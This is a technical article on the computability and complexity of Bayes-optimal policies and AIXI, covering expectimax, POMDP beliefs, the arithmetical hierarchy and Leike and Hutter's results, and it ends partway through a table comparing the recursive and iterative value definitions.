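# Computability and complexity of Bayes-optimal policies for restricted environment classes

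## Bayes-optimal policies and what it means to compute one

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected reward for an agent that does not know which environment it is in but can assign a probability to each candidate. The agent uses Bayesian inference to revise those probabilities as evidence comes in. The same definition covers a gambler at slot machines with unknown odds, a robot with noisy sensors, and AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent whose candidates are all the environments that an algorithm can approximate from below. How hard it is to find the optimal action depends on the class of candidates. A short finite list may need only a few sums, while for some infinite classes no algorithm can find the optimal action.

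### Environments, policies and value

At each step t, an agent picks an action aₜ from a finite set, and an environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the standard definitions. A policy π maps each history to an action, or to a probability for each action. An environment ν maps each history and action to a probability for every possible next percept, and these probabilities may depend on the whole history.

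An environment is a measure if its percept probabilities add up to one at every step. AIXI's class also contains environments whose probabilities add up to less than one. These are semimeasures, and the missing probability stands for the chance that the environment stops.

Comparing policies requires a single number for a whole stream of rewards. With a finite horizon m, the agent adds up the first m rewards and ignores the rest. With an infinite horizon a plain sum may diverge, so each reward rₜ gets a weight γₜ ≥ 0, and all the weights together must have a finite total. Write Γₜ for the total weight from step t onwards. The discounted value of policy π after a history h of t − 1 steps is

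V(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · E[ γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + … | h ],

where E is the expectation when π acts in ν. Dividing by Γₜ keeps the value between 0 and 1. The optimal value V(h) is the highest value that any policy reaches after h. Under the conditions above (finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards, finite total weight) some deterministic policy reaches it after every history.

Discounting helps computation by making the far future negligible. The ε-effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the current remaining weight is left. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use it to replace the infinite sum with a finite one, with an error of at most ε in the value. For geometric weights γᵗ with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 459 steps at any age of the agent. For weights 1/t² and the same ε, it is about 99t, so an agent at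 step 1,000 has to look about 99,000 steps ahead.

### The Bayes mixture and the expectimax formula

Now let the true environment be unknown. The agent has a countable class of environments and a prior, which gives each environment ν in the class a positive weight w(ν). The Bayes mixture ξ is the weighted sum

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ),

taken over every ν in the class. As *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) points out, the mixture is itself an environment. Learning therefore needs no machinery of its own. After a history h, the weight of ν becomes w(ν) times the probability that ν gave to the percepts in h, divided by the probability that ξ gave to them. Environments that predicted badly lose weight, and the prediction of ξ for the next percept is the average under the new weights. The same paper also notes the price: a naive calculation takes time proportional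 to the number of environments for every new percept.

A Bayes-optimal policy is an optimal policy for the Bayes mixture ξ. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and strictly better in one. This is weaker support for the policy than it seems, because Leike showed that every policy has this property over the class of all computable environments. A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal only relative to the chosen prior, and a bad prior can make the agent behave badly.

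The optimal action comes from working backwards. Let Vₖ(h) be the best expected total reward when k steps remain after history h, and set V₀ = 0. Then

Vₖ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | ha) · [ r + Vₖ₋₁(hae) ],

where r is the reward contained in the percept e. The agent takes the action a that attains the maximum. Unrolled from the first step, and with discount weights put in, the formula becomes

V = (1/Γ₁) · maxₐ₁ Σₑ₁ maxₐ₂ Σₑ₂ … maxₐₘ Σₑₘ (γ₁r₁ + … + γₘrₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ),

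and for an infinite horizon one lets m grow without bound. This alternation of maximum and average is the expectimax formula. The order of the operators matters: the choice of a₂ stands to the right of the sum over e₁, so the agent may let its second action depend on its first percept.

A small example illustrates the benefit. It has two environments, A with prior weight 0.6 and B with prior weight 0.4, and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.7 in both environments. The risky action gives 1 in A and 0 in B, so trying it once reveals the true environment. Rewards are not discounted.

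With one step left, the safe action is worth 0.7 and the risky action 0.6, so the agent plays safe. With two steps left, the risky action comes out ahead. With probability 0.6 it pays 1 and the agent collects another 1 by repeating it; with probability 0.4 it pays 0 and the agent falls back on the safe 0.7. That gives 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 0.7 = 1.48, against 1.4 for playing safe twice. With three steps left the figures are:

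- risky first: 0.6 · 3 + 0.4 · (0 + 0.7 + 0.7) = 2.36
- safe first, then the best continuation: 0.7 + 1.48 = 2.18
- safe throughout: 2.1

The agent starts with the action with the lower immediate payoff because the information it gains is worth more than the 0.1 it gives up. The formula already includes the value of exploration, so it needs no separate bonus. With prior weight p on A and k steps left, the risky action is the better first move when p exceeds 0.7/(0.3k + 0.7). This cut-off falls from 0.7 with one step left to about 0.54 with two and 0.44 with three.

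An agent that knew which environment it was in before the first step would do better still, collecting 3 in A and 2.1 in B, or 2.64 on average. Leike proves more generally that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments, but the optimal value in the mixture is at most the weighted average of the separate optimal values. It can be lower because the agent must use the same policy in all the environments until it has told them apart.

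### Decision processes with visible and hidden states

General environments have unlimited memory, but most practical algorithms assume much less. A Markov decision process (MDP) has finitely many states. The agent sees the current state, and the next state and reward depend only on that state and the chosen action, so the agent can forget the rest of the history.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the state is hidden and the agent gets only observations that depend on it. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, describe a POMDP by a finite table T(o, q′ | q, a), the probability that action a in state q produces observation o and leads to state q′. Rewards depend on the states and actions. The agent keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each state given the history. After it takes action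 a and sees observation o, the new belief is

b′(q′) = [ Σ b(q) · T(o, q′ | q, a) ] / P(o | b, a).

The sum runs over all states q. The denominator is the same expression summed over all q′. It equals the probability of seeing o, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to one.

If the reward counts as part of the observation, the two-environment example is a POMDP whose hidden state is either A or B and never changes. The safe action leaves the belief in A at 0.6, and the risky action sends it to 1 or 0. Suppose instead that the risky action pays 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.3 in B. After a reward of 1, the belief in A is 0.6 · 0.8 / (0.6 · 0.8 + 0.4 · 0.3) = 0.8. After a reward of 0, it is 0.3. Each further try changes the belief but never makes it exactly 1, so the agent can reach infinitely many beliefs even though there are only two states.

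Fijalkow and colleagues make the same translation for a multi-environment MDP, which is a finite list of MDPs on the same states, one of which is the true MDP throughout. Adding a prior over the list gives a POMDP whose hidden part, the identity of the true MDP, never changes. A Bayes-optimal policy for the list is therefore an optimal policy for that POMDP, and any POMDP algorithm applies. Hardness results for general POMDPs need not apply, because these POMDPs are a special case.

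### Four tasks

"Computing the Bayes-optimal policy" can mean several things, and a class of environments may allow one of them and rule out another.

- Approximating the value: given ε, produce a number within ε of the optimal value.
- Choosing an exactly optimal action: produce an action that attains the maximum in the expectimax formula.
- Choosing an ε-optimal action: act so that the policy's value stays within ε of the optimal value after every history.
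- Deciding a threshold problem: given a number q, answer yes or no to whether some policy has value above q.

The example shows how they differ. Suppose the prior weight p of environment A is now given by a program instead of being fixed at 0.6. For any requested error, the program prints a fraction within that error of p. With one step left, the optimal value is the larger of 0.7 and p, which is easy to approximate. An ε-optimal choice is also easy to compute. A policy that approximates p to within ε/2, then takes the risky action if the result is above 0.7 and the safe one otherwise, loses at most ε/2.

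No algorithm can make an exactly optimal choice for every such program. Suppose that an algorithm C could. We can then write a program for p that runs C on the program's own text (a standard construction in computability theory allows this) and prints 0.7 until C halts. The program then moves p away from 0.7 by less than the error it has already allowed for. It moves p upwards if C chose the safe action and downwards if C chose the risky one, which makes C's choice wrong. The difficulty comes from near-ties. If the two actions are exactly equal, either is optimal, but no finite approximation can show that they are equal.

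The threshold problem has the same difficulty. If the value is above q, a close enough approximation will prove it, but if the value equals q, no approximation will settle the question. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (Latha, Žikelić and colleagues, 2026) reports this gap for discounted rewards in robust POMDPs, in which an adversary chooses the transition probabilities from a permitted set. An algorithm can approximate the expected value to any precision and can confirm that it exceeds q whenever it does, but no algorithm can decide in every case whether it exceeds q. The inputs are rational numbers, so the difficulty does not come from an awkward prior, as it does in the example. Conversely, answers to threshold questions are always enough to approximate the value to any precision. For example, ten well-chosen questions narrow a value between 0 and 1 to an interval of width about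 0.001.

One way to avoid having to resolve exact ties is to accept either answer when the threshold lies within ε of the value. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines an approximate threshold problem of this kind.

Small losses add up over many steps, but a policy is still ε-optimal if it loses less than ε/2 at the first choice, ε/4 at the second, ε/8 at the third and so on, because the total stays below ε. Requiring ε-optimality after every history is stronger than requiring it only at the start. As Leike notes, a policy within ε of the best at the start may be much worse after a history that was too improbable to affect the initial value much.

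*Learning is planning* (2012) describes exact Bayes-optimal behaviour in general MDPs as impossible to compute efficiently, and ε-optimal behaviour as easier but still intractable. It therefore adopts a looser goal, behaviour that is ε-optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps.

### A fixed environment and an environment as input

Results also differ in what the algorithm takes as input. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) fix one environment, the universal mixture, and ask how hard it is to compute an optimal action when the input is a history. A single environment can still encode infinitely many hard problems, because different histories can encode different problems. For instance, one can build an environment in which, after n ones followed by a zero, the right action depends on whether program number n ever halts.

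Computability is trivial when only finitely many inputs are possible. Some finite table holds all the right answers, and a program that looks them up exists even if nobody knows which table is correct. The optimal policy for a fixed lifetime of m steps is such a table, so Leike and Hutter treat the lifetime as part of the input and ask for one algorithm that handles every m.

Results about POMDPs usually concern an algorithm that receives the environment as input, as a finite table of probabilities. "POMDP planning is undecidable" is a claim about such algorithms. For a single POMDP and threshold, the answer is yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved, as Fijalkow and colleagues report it, that no single algorithm can take an arbitrary POMDP with a set of target states and return the highest probability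 of reaching them. The impossibility proof for the algorithm C above also concerned an algorithm that receives the environment as input. For any single value of p, a program that always prints "safe" or one that always prints "risky" is correct.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

Some undecidable problems are harder than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by the quantifiers needed to define them. In the table, S is a relation that an algorithm can check, and n and m are numbers that encode programs, except in the top row, where they are ordinary numbers.

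| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Δ⁰₁ | an algorithm answers yes or no | Is n even? |
| Σ⁰₁ | there is a k with S(n, k) | Does program n halt? |
| Π⁰₁ | for all k, S(n, k) | Does program n run forever? |
| Δ⁰₂ | has both a Σ⁰₂ and a Π⁰₂ form | Does program n halt while program m runs forever? |
| Σ⁰₂ | there is a j such that for all k, S(n, j, k) | Does program n halt on only finitely many inputs? |
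| Π⁰₂ | for all j there is a k with S(n, j, k) | Does program n halt on every input? |
| Δ⁰₃ | has both a Σ⁰₃ and a Π⁰₃ form | Does program n halt on every input while program m fails to halt on at least one? |

Σ⁰₃ and Π⁰₃ continue the pattern with three alternating quantifiers. For a Σ⁰₁ problem, one can run a program that eventually halts if the answer is yes and runs forever if it is no. Halting on every input is harder to establish, since the program must stop on each of infinitely many inputs. Dartmouth's *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011) cover the two questions about halting on many inputs and classify them as complete for their levels. A problem is hard for a level if an algorithm can translate every problem of that level into it, and complete if it also belongs to the level. The ranking can also be described using oracles, since Σ⁰₂ problems behave for a computer with a device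 that answers every halting question as Σ⁰₁ problems do for an ordinary computer.

By Shoenfield's limit lemma, which Terwijn (2002) states, the Δ⁰₂ sets are exactly the limit computable sets. A function is limit computable if some algorithm produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if we can't tell when the guesses have become right. For example, an algorithm for the halting problem can guess "runs forever" and switch to "halts" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once, but no algorithm can always tell whether it will still change. A proof of the lemma in lecture notes from Dartmouth uses the fact that a halting oracle can decide whether the guess will change again after step s.

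Leike and Hutter compare a limit computable function to an anytime algorithm, which gives a preliminary answer whenever it is stopped. They argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable if it is to guide practical research, and they show that AIXI is not, although an ε-optimal version of it is.

Values are real numbers, so the ranking must cover real-valued functions. Such a function is computable if an algorithm can approximate it to any requested precision, and lower semicomputable if an algorithm produces increasing approximations that converge to it, without indicating how close they are. Leike and Hutter instead rank a function f by the set of pairs (x, q) with f(x) > q. This set is Σ⁰₁ exactly when f is lower semicomputable. Their definition of a computable function is slightly stricter than the one above, because an algorithm must also answer correctly when f(x) equals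 q, the case that makes threshold problems harder than approximation.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity classes group computable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in that length. Finding the maximum probability of reaching a target in an MDP takes polynomial time. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, such as an assignment of true and false that satisfies a given logical formula. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. Most complexity theorists believe that both inclusions are strict, though P versus NP is still open.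 "Hard" and "complete" mean the same as in the arithmetical hierarchy, except that the translation must run in polynomial time.

Expectimax searches a tree of possible futures. With two actions and three possible percepts, the tree has 6ᵐ branches after m steps, more than 60 million for m = 10. Searching it takes time exponential in m, but an algorithm that explores one branch at a time stores only that branch and the best totals so far, so its memory grows roughly in proportion to m.

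The result also depends on the input encoding. Brice and colleagues write the horizon in unary, as k strokes for k steps, so time polynomial in the number of steps is also polynomial in the input length. In binary, a horizon of a million steps takes only 20 digits, so an algorithm that counted through the steps would need time exponential in the number of digits.

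## How hard AIXI's choices are over all lower semicomputable environments

The optimal value over AIXI's class, the lower semicomputable environments, is limit computable. Near-optimal actions are no harder to find, but exactly optimal actions can be harder because actions can tie in value. In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2017) place these tasks in the arithmetical hierarchy, combining results from their two 2015 papers.

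### Why the class contains environments that stop

To compute a Bayes mixture, even approximately, an algorithm needs a list of the environments in it. No algorithm can list all the computable measures and nothing else, even in the simple case of predicting a sequence of zeros and ones without taking any actions. If an algorithm could, mixing the listed measures with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on would give a computable mixture. A program could then print an infinite sequence by always choosing a next digit to which the mixture gives a probability of at most 0.6. (At least one of the two digits has probability at most 0.5, so an approximate calculation can find a suitable one.) The mixture would give the first t digits of this sequence a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ. But the sequence is computable, so the measure that predicts it with certainty is on the list with some weight w, and the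 mixture must give the first t digits a probability of at least w. This is a contradiction when t is large enough that 0.6ᵗ is less than w.

Semimeasures avoid the problem. An algorithm can list all programs and treat each one's output as increasing lower bounds on percept probabilities, ignoring any increase that would push a total above one. A program that stalls then still defines an environment, one that may stop. In the construction that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes, machine number i on such a list contributes 2^(−K(i)) to the weight of its environment, where K(i) is the length of the shortest program that prints i. Simple environments therefore get more weight. An algorithm can also approximate the weights from below, because its estimate of K(i) can only fall as it finds shorter programs.

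The universal mixture ξ is the weighted sum of all the environments on the list. At stage k, an algorithm adds up the first k of them, using its k-th approximation of each weight and each probability. The total never falls as k grows, and it converges to ξ. The mixture is therefore lower semicomputable and belongs to the same class as the environments it sums, so every upper bound for environments in the class also applies to AIXI.

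### Why conditional probabilities are harder

Let ξ(h) denote the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts in a history h, given the actions in h. To predict the next percept e after action a, the agent needs the conditional probability ξ(hae)/ξ(h). An algorithm can approximate the numerator and denominator from below, but the ratio of the approximations may rise or fall. If successive approximations of the numerator are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and those of the denominator are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6, the ratio goes from 0.5 to 0.33 and back to 0.5. The ratio still converges because ξ(h) is positive, so the conditional probability is limit computable.

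The conditional probability that ξ gives to the next percept is not lower semicomputable. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved this for the conditional probabilities of Solomonoff's prior M, the counterpart of ξ for sequences without actions. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine fed random bits prints a string that begins with x. Tom Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof, which uses Solomonoff's theorem that on any computable sequence, the probability M gives to the correct next digit converges to 1.

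Suppose that an algorithm could approximate M's conditional probabilities from below. Start with the empty string and repeat two steps:

1. Search for a continuation after which M gives the digit 0 a probability above 1/2. One always exists, because M would learn to predict an endless run of zeros.
2. Append that continuation, followed by the digit 1.

The search succeeds each time because a lower bound above 1/2 eventually appears, so the resulting infinite sequence is computable. M's probability for the correct next digit should then converge to 1. But at infinitely many places the next digit is 1 and M gives it a probability below 1/2, which is a contradiction.

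For this reason, the class is defined by the probability of a whole percept sequence. Leike and Hutter point out that if the definition instead required an environment's conditional probabilities to be lower semicomputable, the mixture's own conditional probabilities would not be, so the mixture would fall outside its class. Rescaling M so that its conditional probabilities sum to one also loses lower semicomputability, since the rescaled version is only limit computable.

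### The optimal value is limit computable

The bounds in this section use the recursive value, which counts every reward the agent receives, including those received before the environment stops. An older definition, the iterative value, counts only rewards in histories that never end. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and the discount weights are lower semicomputable.

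Let ν be any environment in the class and h a history of t − 1 steps with positive probability. Define

Nₘ(h) = maxₐ Σₑ [ γₜ · r · ν(hae) + Nₘ(hae) ],

where r is the reward in e, and set Nₘ(h) = 0 once h has m steps. This is the expectimax calculation up to step m, before dividing by the probability of h. The optimal value is

V(h) = limₘ Nₘ(h) / (Γₜ · ν(h)).

The proof that V is limit computable has three steps:

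1. For fixed m, the formula for Nₘ(h) uses only sums, products and maxima of numbers that are not negative. If the approximations of ν and γ rise, the result cannot fall, so Nₘ(h) is lower semicomputable.
2. Raising m by one adds only terms that are zero or positive. Nₘ(h) therefore never falls as m grows, and an algorithm can raise m and refine its approximations at the same time. The limit of Nₘ(h) is lower semicomputable too.
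3. The denominator is a product of two lower semicomputable numbers. V(h) is thus a quotient of two quantities that an algorithm can approximate from below. As with the conditional probabilities, the quotient of the approximations converges, but it may rise and fall on the way.

Negative rewards would break the second step, since a longer horizon could then lower the total.

### Testing for a tie costs one level

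V(ha) denotes the value of taking action a after history h and acting optimally from then on. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest V(ha). The current estimates for two actions α and β are not enough to determine which has the higher value. V(hα) is strictly greater than V(hβ) exactly when there is a margin 1/j and a stage k₀ such that, for all k ≥ k₀, the k-th estimate for α exceeds the k-th estimate for β by at least 1/j. This condition is Σ⁰₂ because it has the form "there is, for all". Its negation, that β is at least as good as α, is Π⁰₂.

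A fixed order of preference among the actions breaks ties and so defines a single policy. The policy takes action a if a is strictly better than every action before it in the order and at least as good as every action after it. This condition combines finitely many Σ⁰₂ and Π⁰₂ statements, so Leike concludes that the policy is Δ⁰₃. The result holds for every environment in the class, and for AIXI with any universal machine.

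An algorithm that picks the action with the highest current estimate does better than this bound suggests. If one action is strictly best, the algorithm eventually settles on it. If α and β tie for best, their estimates may keep overtaking each other, so the algorithm may never settle on one. Even then, from some stage on it chooses only optimal actions, because the estimates for worse actions eventually stay below those for α and β.

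### Near-optimal choices are limit computable

An algorithm that accepts a small loss does not need to detect ties. Given a history and a tolerance δ, it keeps refining its estimates of the actions' values and maintains one current choice. It switches only when another action's estimate exceeds the current choice's by more than δ.

This algorithm always settles on one action. Once all estimates are within δ/4 of their limits, each switch raises the true value of the current choice by more than δ/2. Values lie between 0 and 1, so only finitely many switches can follow. After the last switch, no other action is better than the current choice by more than δ. Leike and Hutter get the same effect in their proof by rounding values to a finite grid of fractions.

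This guarantee covers one choice followed by optimal behaviour. An ε-optimal policy must keep the total loss from all its choices within ε, but Leike and Hutter's proof uses the same tolerance at every step and does not account for the later losses, which can add up to a large total. In an environment where α gives reward 1 and β gives reward 0 at every step, with discount weights 0.99ᵗ, taking β once and α ever after loses 0.01 of the value. A policy with a fixed tolerance of 0.01 may therefore take β every time and get a value of 0, when 1 was available.

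The halving tolerances described earlier repair the proof. If the policy uses tolerance δₜ at step t, its total loss L(h) after a history of t − 1 steps satisfies

L(h) ≤ δₜ + (Γₜ₊₁/Γₜ) · (expected loss from step t + 1 on) ≤ δₜ + δₜ₊₁ + δₜ₊₂ + …

With δₖ = ε · 2⁻ᵏ, the loss from step t on is at most ε · 2¹⁻ᵗ, which never exceeds ε and tends to zero. The algorithm can read the step number from the length of the history, so the policy remains limit computable. Leike notes that ε can shrink over time at any computable rate without changing the policy's level.

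A better approximation of the value would not directly improve this result. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives conditions under which the value function is lower semicomputable. But it notes that the proof for ε-optimal AIXI uses only limit computability, and that conditioning on a history often destroys lower semicomputability.

### No AIXI is computable

The upper bounds leave open whether AIXI is easier to compute than they imply. Leike and Hutter rule out that it is computable by showing that, for every universal machine, no computable policy is optimal in the universal mixture.

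Suppose that a computable policy π were optimal. Then one can build an environment μ that rewards any departure from π:

- As long as all the agent's actions match those of π, every reward is 0.
- From the first action that differs from π, every reward is 1, whatever the agent does next.

Since π is computable, so is μ. It therefore belongs to the class and has a positive prior weight w(μ).

Now let π act in μ. The actions are always those π chooses, so it receives only zeros. Let pₜ be the probability that ξ gives to the first t of these percepts. As t grows, pₜ never increases, and it stays at or above w(μ) because μ gives these percepts probability 1. It therefore converges to some c > 0. After t steps, ξ gives a probability of at least c/pₜ that the rewards stay 0 forever under π. Since c/pₜ converges to 1, the value of π in the mixture converges to 0. By assumption π is optimal, so the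 optimal value also converges to 0.

After t steps, the posterior weight of μ is w(μ)/pₜ, which is at least w(μ). An agent that departs from π at this point receives a reward of 1 at every later step if μ is the true environment. Departing is therefore always worth at least w(μ), which contradicts the convergence of the optimal value to 0.

The argument shows only that a computable policy eventually loses at least about w(μ), a weight that shrinks exponentially with the length of the shortest description of μ. If that description takes 100 bits, the guaranteed loss is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. For a given ε and an arbitrary universal machine, the proof therefore does not rule out a computable ε-optimal policy.

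### An environment in which exact choices are Π⁰₂-hard

Leike and Hutter also show that exact optimality in a single environment of the class can require answers to Π⁰₂ questions. Their construction works for any Π⁰₂ set, and the question whether program n halts on every input serves as an example. For each input i = 0, 1, 2, …, let the environment ρᵢ work as follows:

- At each step it produces the observation 1 or 0 with probability 1/2 each, and a reward of 0, until the first 0 appears. Let n be the number of ones before it.
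- If the agent's next action is β, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step.
- If the next action is α, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts on input i. Otherwise the environment stops.

Each ρᵢ is lower semicomputable because an algorithm can run program n on input i and raise the probability of the rewards after α if the program halts. The full environment is the mixture that gives each ρᵢ weight 2^(−i−1).

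After n ones and a zero, β has value 1, and the value of α is the total weight of the inputs on which program n halts. For instance, if the program fails to halt only on input 3, α has value 1 − 1/16 = 0.9375. The two actions tie exactly when the program halts on every input. If the agent breaks ties in favor of α, it takes α in exactly those cases, so its policy decides a Π⁰₂-complete problem.

The result depends on the rule for ties, because a policy that always takes β is also optimal in this environment and is trivially computable. A variant that Leike and Hutter do not give removes this dependence by using programs with a halting oracle, which compute exactly the limit computable functions. If oracle program n, run on input n, outputs "α" or "β", the environment reduces the value of that action below 1, and the other action is worth exactly 1. Such an environment exists in the class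 because "oracle program n outputs α on input n" is a Σ⁰₂ statement. Its negation has the form "for all i there is a k", and ρᵢ can check the part that concerns i, as before.

Suppose that a limit computable policy π were optimal in this environment. Then some oracle program d outputs, for every n, the action that π takes after n ones and a zero (when every earlier action was α and every earlier reward was 0). When n = d, the environment reduces the value of the action that π takes, so the other action is better and π is not optimal. Therefore no limit computable policy is optimal in this environment, however it breaks ties.

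### A universal machine for which near-optimal choices solve the halting problem

Near-optimal policies are limit computable, but Leike and Hutter show that for some universal machines they are not computable. Let ξ be any universal mixture. The environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until the first observation 0. If n ones came before it, the next action has these consequences in ν:

- After α, the agent receives a reward of 1/2 at every later step.
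- After β, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step if program n halts. If program n runs for ever, the environment stops.

The new mixture ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ still gives positive weight to every environment in the class, so it is also universal, and it corresponds to a different choice of universal machine. Because ν and ξ give the same probability to everything that happens before the critical action, their relative weights stay at four to one, so at that action ν has posterior weight 4/5 and ξ has 1/5.

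Values lie between 0 and 1, which limits how much ξ can matter:

| | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| Program n halts | at most 4/5 · 1/2 + 1/5 = 3/5 | at least 4/5 |
| Program n runs for ever | at least 4/5 · 1/2 = 2/5 | at most 1/5 |

In both cases, the better action's value is at least 1/5 higher than the other's. A policy whose value is within 1/9 of optimal must therefore take β exactly when program n halts. (Leike and Hutter give the difference as 1/8 because they do not normalize the weights, but 1/8 is also more than 1/9.) Such a policy could be used to solve the halting problem by giving it the right histories, so every 1/9-optimal policy for this machine, including exact AIXI, is Σ⁰₁-hard.

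### Which bounds depend on the universal machine

The table lists the published bounds for the recursive value. The upper bounds hold for every universal machine and every environment in the class. For ε-optimal behaviour, an upper bound means that some ε-optimal policy has the stated level.

| Policy | Upper bound | Lower bound | Where the lower bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal in one fixed environment | Δ⁰₃ | Π⁰₂-hard | a specially built environment, with a fixed rule for ties |
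| ε-optimal in one fixed environment | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard | a specially built environment |
| Exact AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | not computable | every universal machine |
| Exact AIXI | Δ⁰₃ | Σ⁰₁-hard | a chosen universal machine |
| ε-optimal AIXI | Δ⁰₂ | Σ⁰₁-hard for ε = 1/9 | a chosen universal machine |

Leike and Hutter give the same levels for a finite lifetime when the lifetime is part of the input. If the environment is a known computable measure, both upper bounds drop by one level.

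The choice of universal machine can matter a great deal. Leike shows that for a finite horizon, some make every policy Bayes-optimal.

For ε-optimal AIXI on the chosen machine, the upper and lower bounds match. A halting oracle is enough to compute such a policy, and any such policy is enough to decide the halting problem. For exact AIXI, the bounds leave a gap, since a Σ⁰₁-hard policy may be limit computable. The abstract of the 2017 paper states without qualification that AIXI is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter prove this for the iterative value and a chosen machine, but the bounds in the table do not establish it for the recursive value.

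The difficulty is in making α and β tie, because a universal mixture includes countless environments that treat them slightly differently, and the combined effect of these differences is unknown. Symmetry can cancel this effect. The following argument is not among Leike and Hutter's theorems, but it uses only the constructions above.

Let ξˢ be the mixture ξ with α and β exchanged in one place, the action right after the first observation 0. The average of ξ and ξˢ then offers exactly the same future after α as after β. Let ν now be the environment with the oracle programs, and form the mixture

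½ν + ¼ξ + ¼ξˢ.

This is again a universal mixture. At the critical action, ξ and ξˢ together add the same amount to the value of α as to the value of β. Later actions do not affect the rewards in ν, so ν does not change how the agent should continue. The difference between the two values therefore comes from ν alone. An optimal policy for the mixture must avoid the action whose value ν reduces. No limit computable policy does so after every history, so exact AIXI for this mixture is not limit computable, however ties are broken.

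For an arbitrary universal machine, the proofs above show only that exact AIXI is not computable and that it is in Δ⁰₃. Its exact level within this range depends on how often its best actions tie. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a finite table could settle them and the policy would be limit computable. Leike and Hutter list similar questions as open for the iterative value, namely whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties and whether another produces only finitely many.

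### Should an ideal agent be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent's policy to be limit computable because otherwise no program can produce guesses that converge to the policy's action after every history.

Requiring a limit-computable policy is in one respect stricter than necessary for approximating AIXI's behaviour. Exact AIXI can fail this requirement only because of ties, and an agent loses nothing by switching between equally good actions. For any universal machine and after any history, the algorithm that always picks the action with the highest current estimate picks only optimal actions from some stage on. It approximates AIXI's behaviour as well as a limit-computable policy would, although it may never settle on one action.

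The requirement is otherwise weak. The user cannot tell when the current guess is right, and more computing time does not always improve it. In the numerical example above, the second ratio was further from 0.5 than the first. The user also cannot compute a safe waiting time in advance. If a computable function gave a number of steps after which the guess of a limit-computable 1/9-optimal policy for the chosen machine was final, waiting that long and reading off the action would solve the halting problem. So for any such policy and any computable bound, the time to settle exceeds the bound after some histories.

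An agent can revise its guess about the best action only until it acts, and it has to act at some point. The action then becomes part of the history and can't be taken back. If the agent computes for a million steps before each action, or for a number of steps that grows with its age according to some computable rule, its policy is computable. For every universal machine, such an agent falls short of the optimal value after some histories, and for the chosen machine it falls short by at least 1/5 after some histories.

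## Environments that can stop, and two definitions of value

Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an infinite horizon uses the iterative value, which differs from the recursive value only in environments that can stop. The two values can rank actions differently in those environments, and using the iterative value raises the known bounds on AIXI's policy by one level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

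Leike and Hutter informally interpret a semimeasure's missing probability as the chance that the environment ends, but their proofs do not depend on this interpretation.

### What each definition counts

Let h be a history of t − 1 steps, and write ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, π) for the probability that the next percepts are eₜ…eₖ when policy π acts. The recursive value is

V(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · Σₖ Σ γₖrₖ · ν(eₜ…eₖ | h, π),

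where k runs from t upwards and the inner sum covers all percept sequences eₜ…eₖ. This formula weights each reward by the probability of reaching the step at which it arrives. The iterative value is

W(π, h) = (1/Γₜ) · limₘ Σ (γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ) · ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, π).

This definition weights every reward, even the first, by the probability of reaching step m, and then lets m grow without bound. A history that ends contributes nothing, even if it earned rewards before ending. The definition adapts a standard game-search method that scores whole branches at a fixed depth.

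The formula for the iterative value does not divide by the probability of survival, so Leike and Hutter's description of it as conditioning on surviving forever is not strictly accurate. If an environment gives a reward of 1 at every step but has a 1/2 chance of ending after the first, its iterative value is 1/2, whereas the expected value given survival is 1.

When the environment is a measure, histories continue forever with probability one, so the two definitions agree. The difference still matters for AIXI even when the true environment never ends, because the universal mixture includes environments that do end.

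In Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper, V is the iterative value and W is the recursive value. Leike's 2016 thesis and the 2017 journal paper swap the symbols, and this section follows the later usage. However, both later texts still use V for the iterative value in the proof of the counterexample that comes next.

### How the iterative value picks the worse action

In Leike and Hutter's counterexample, the agent has one choice to make. Action α pays 1 and the environment then ends. Action β pays a small reward ε, and the environment continues forever with rewards of 0. With ε = 0.01 and discount weights 2⁻ᵗ, the values are:

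| First action | Recursive value | Iterative value |
|---|---|---|
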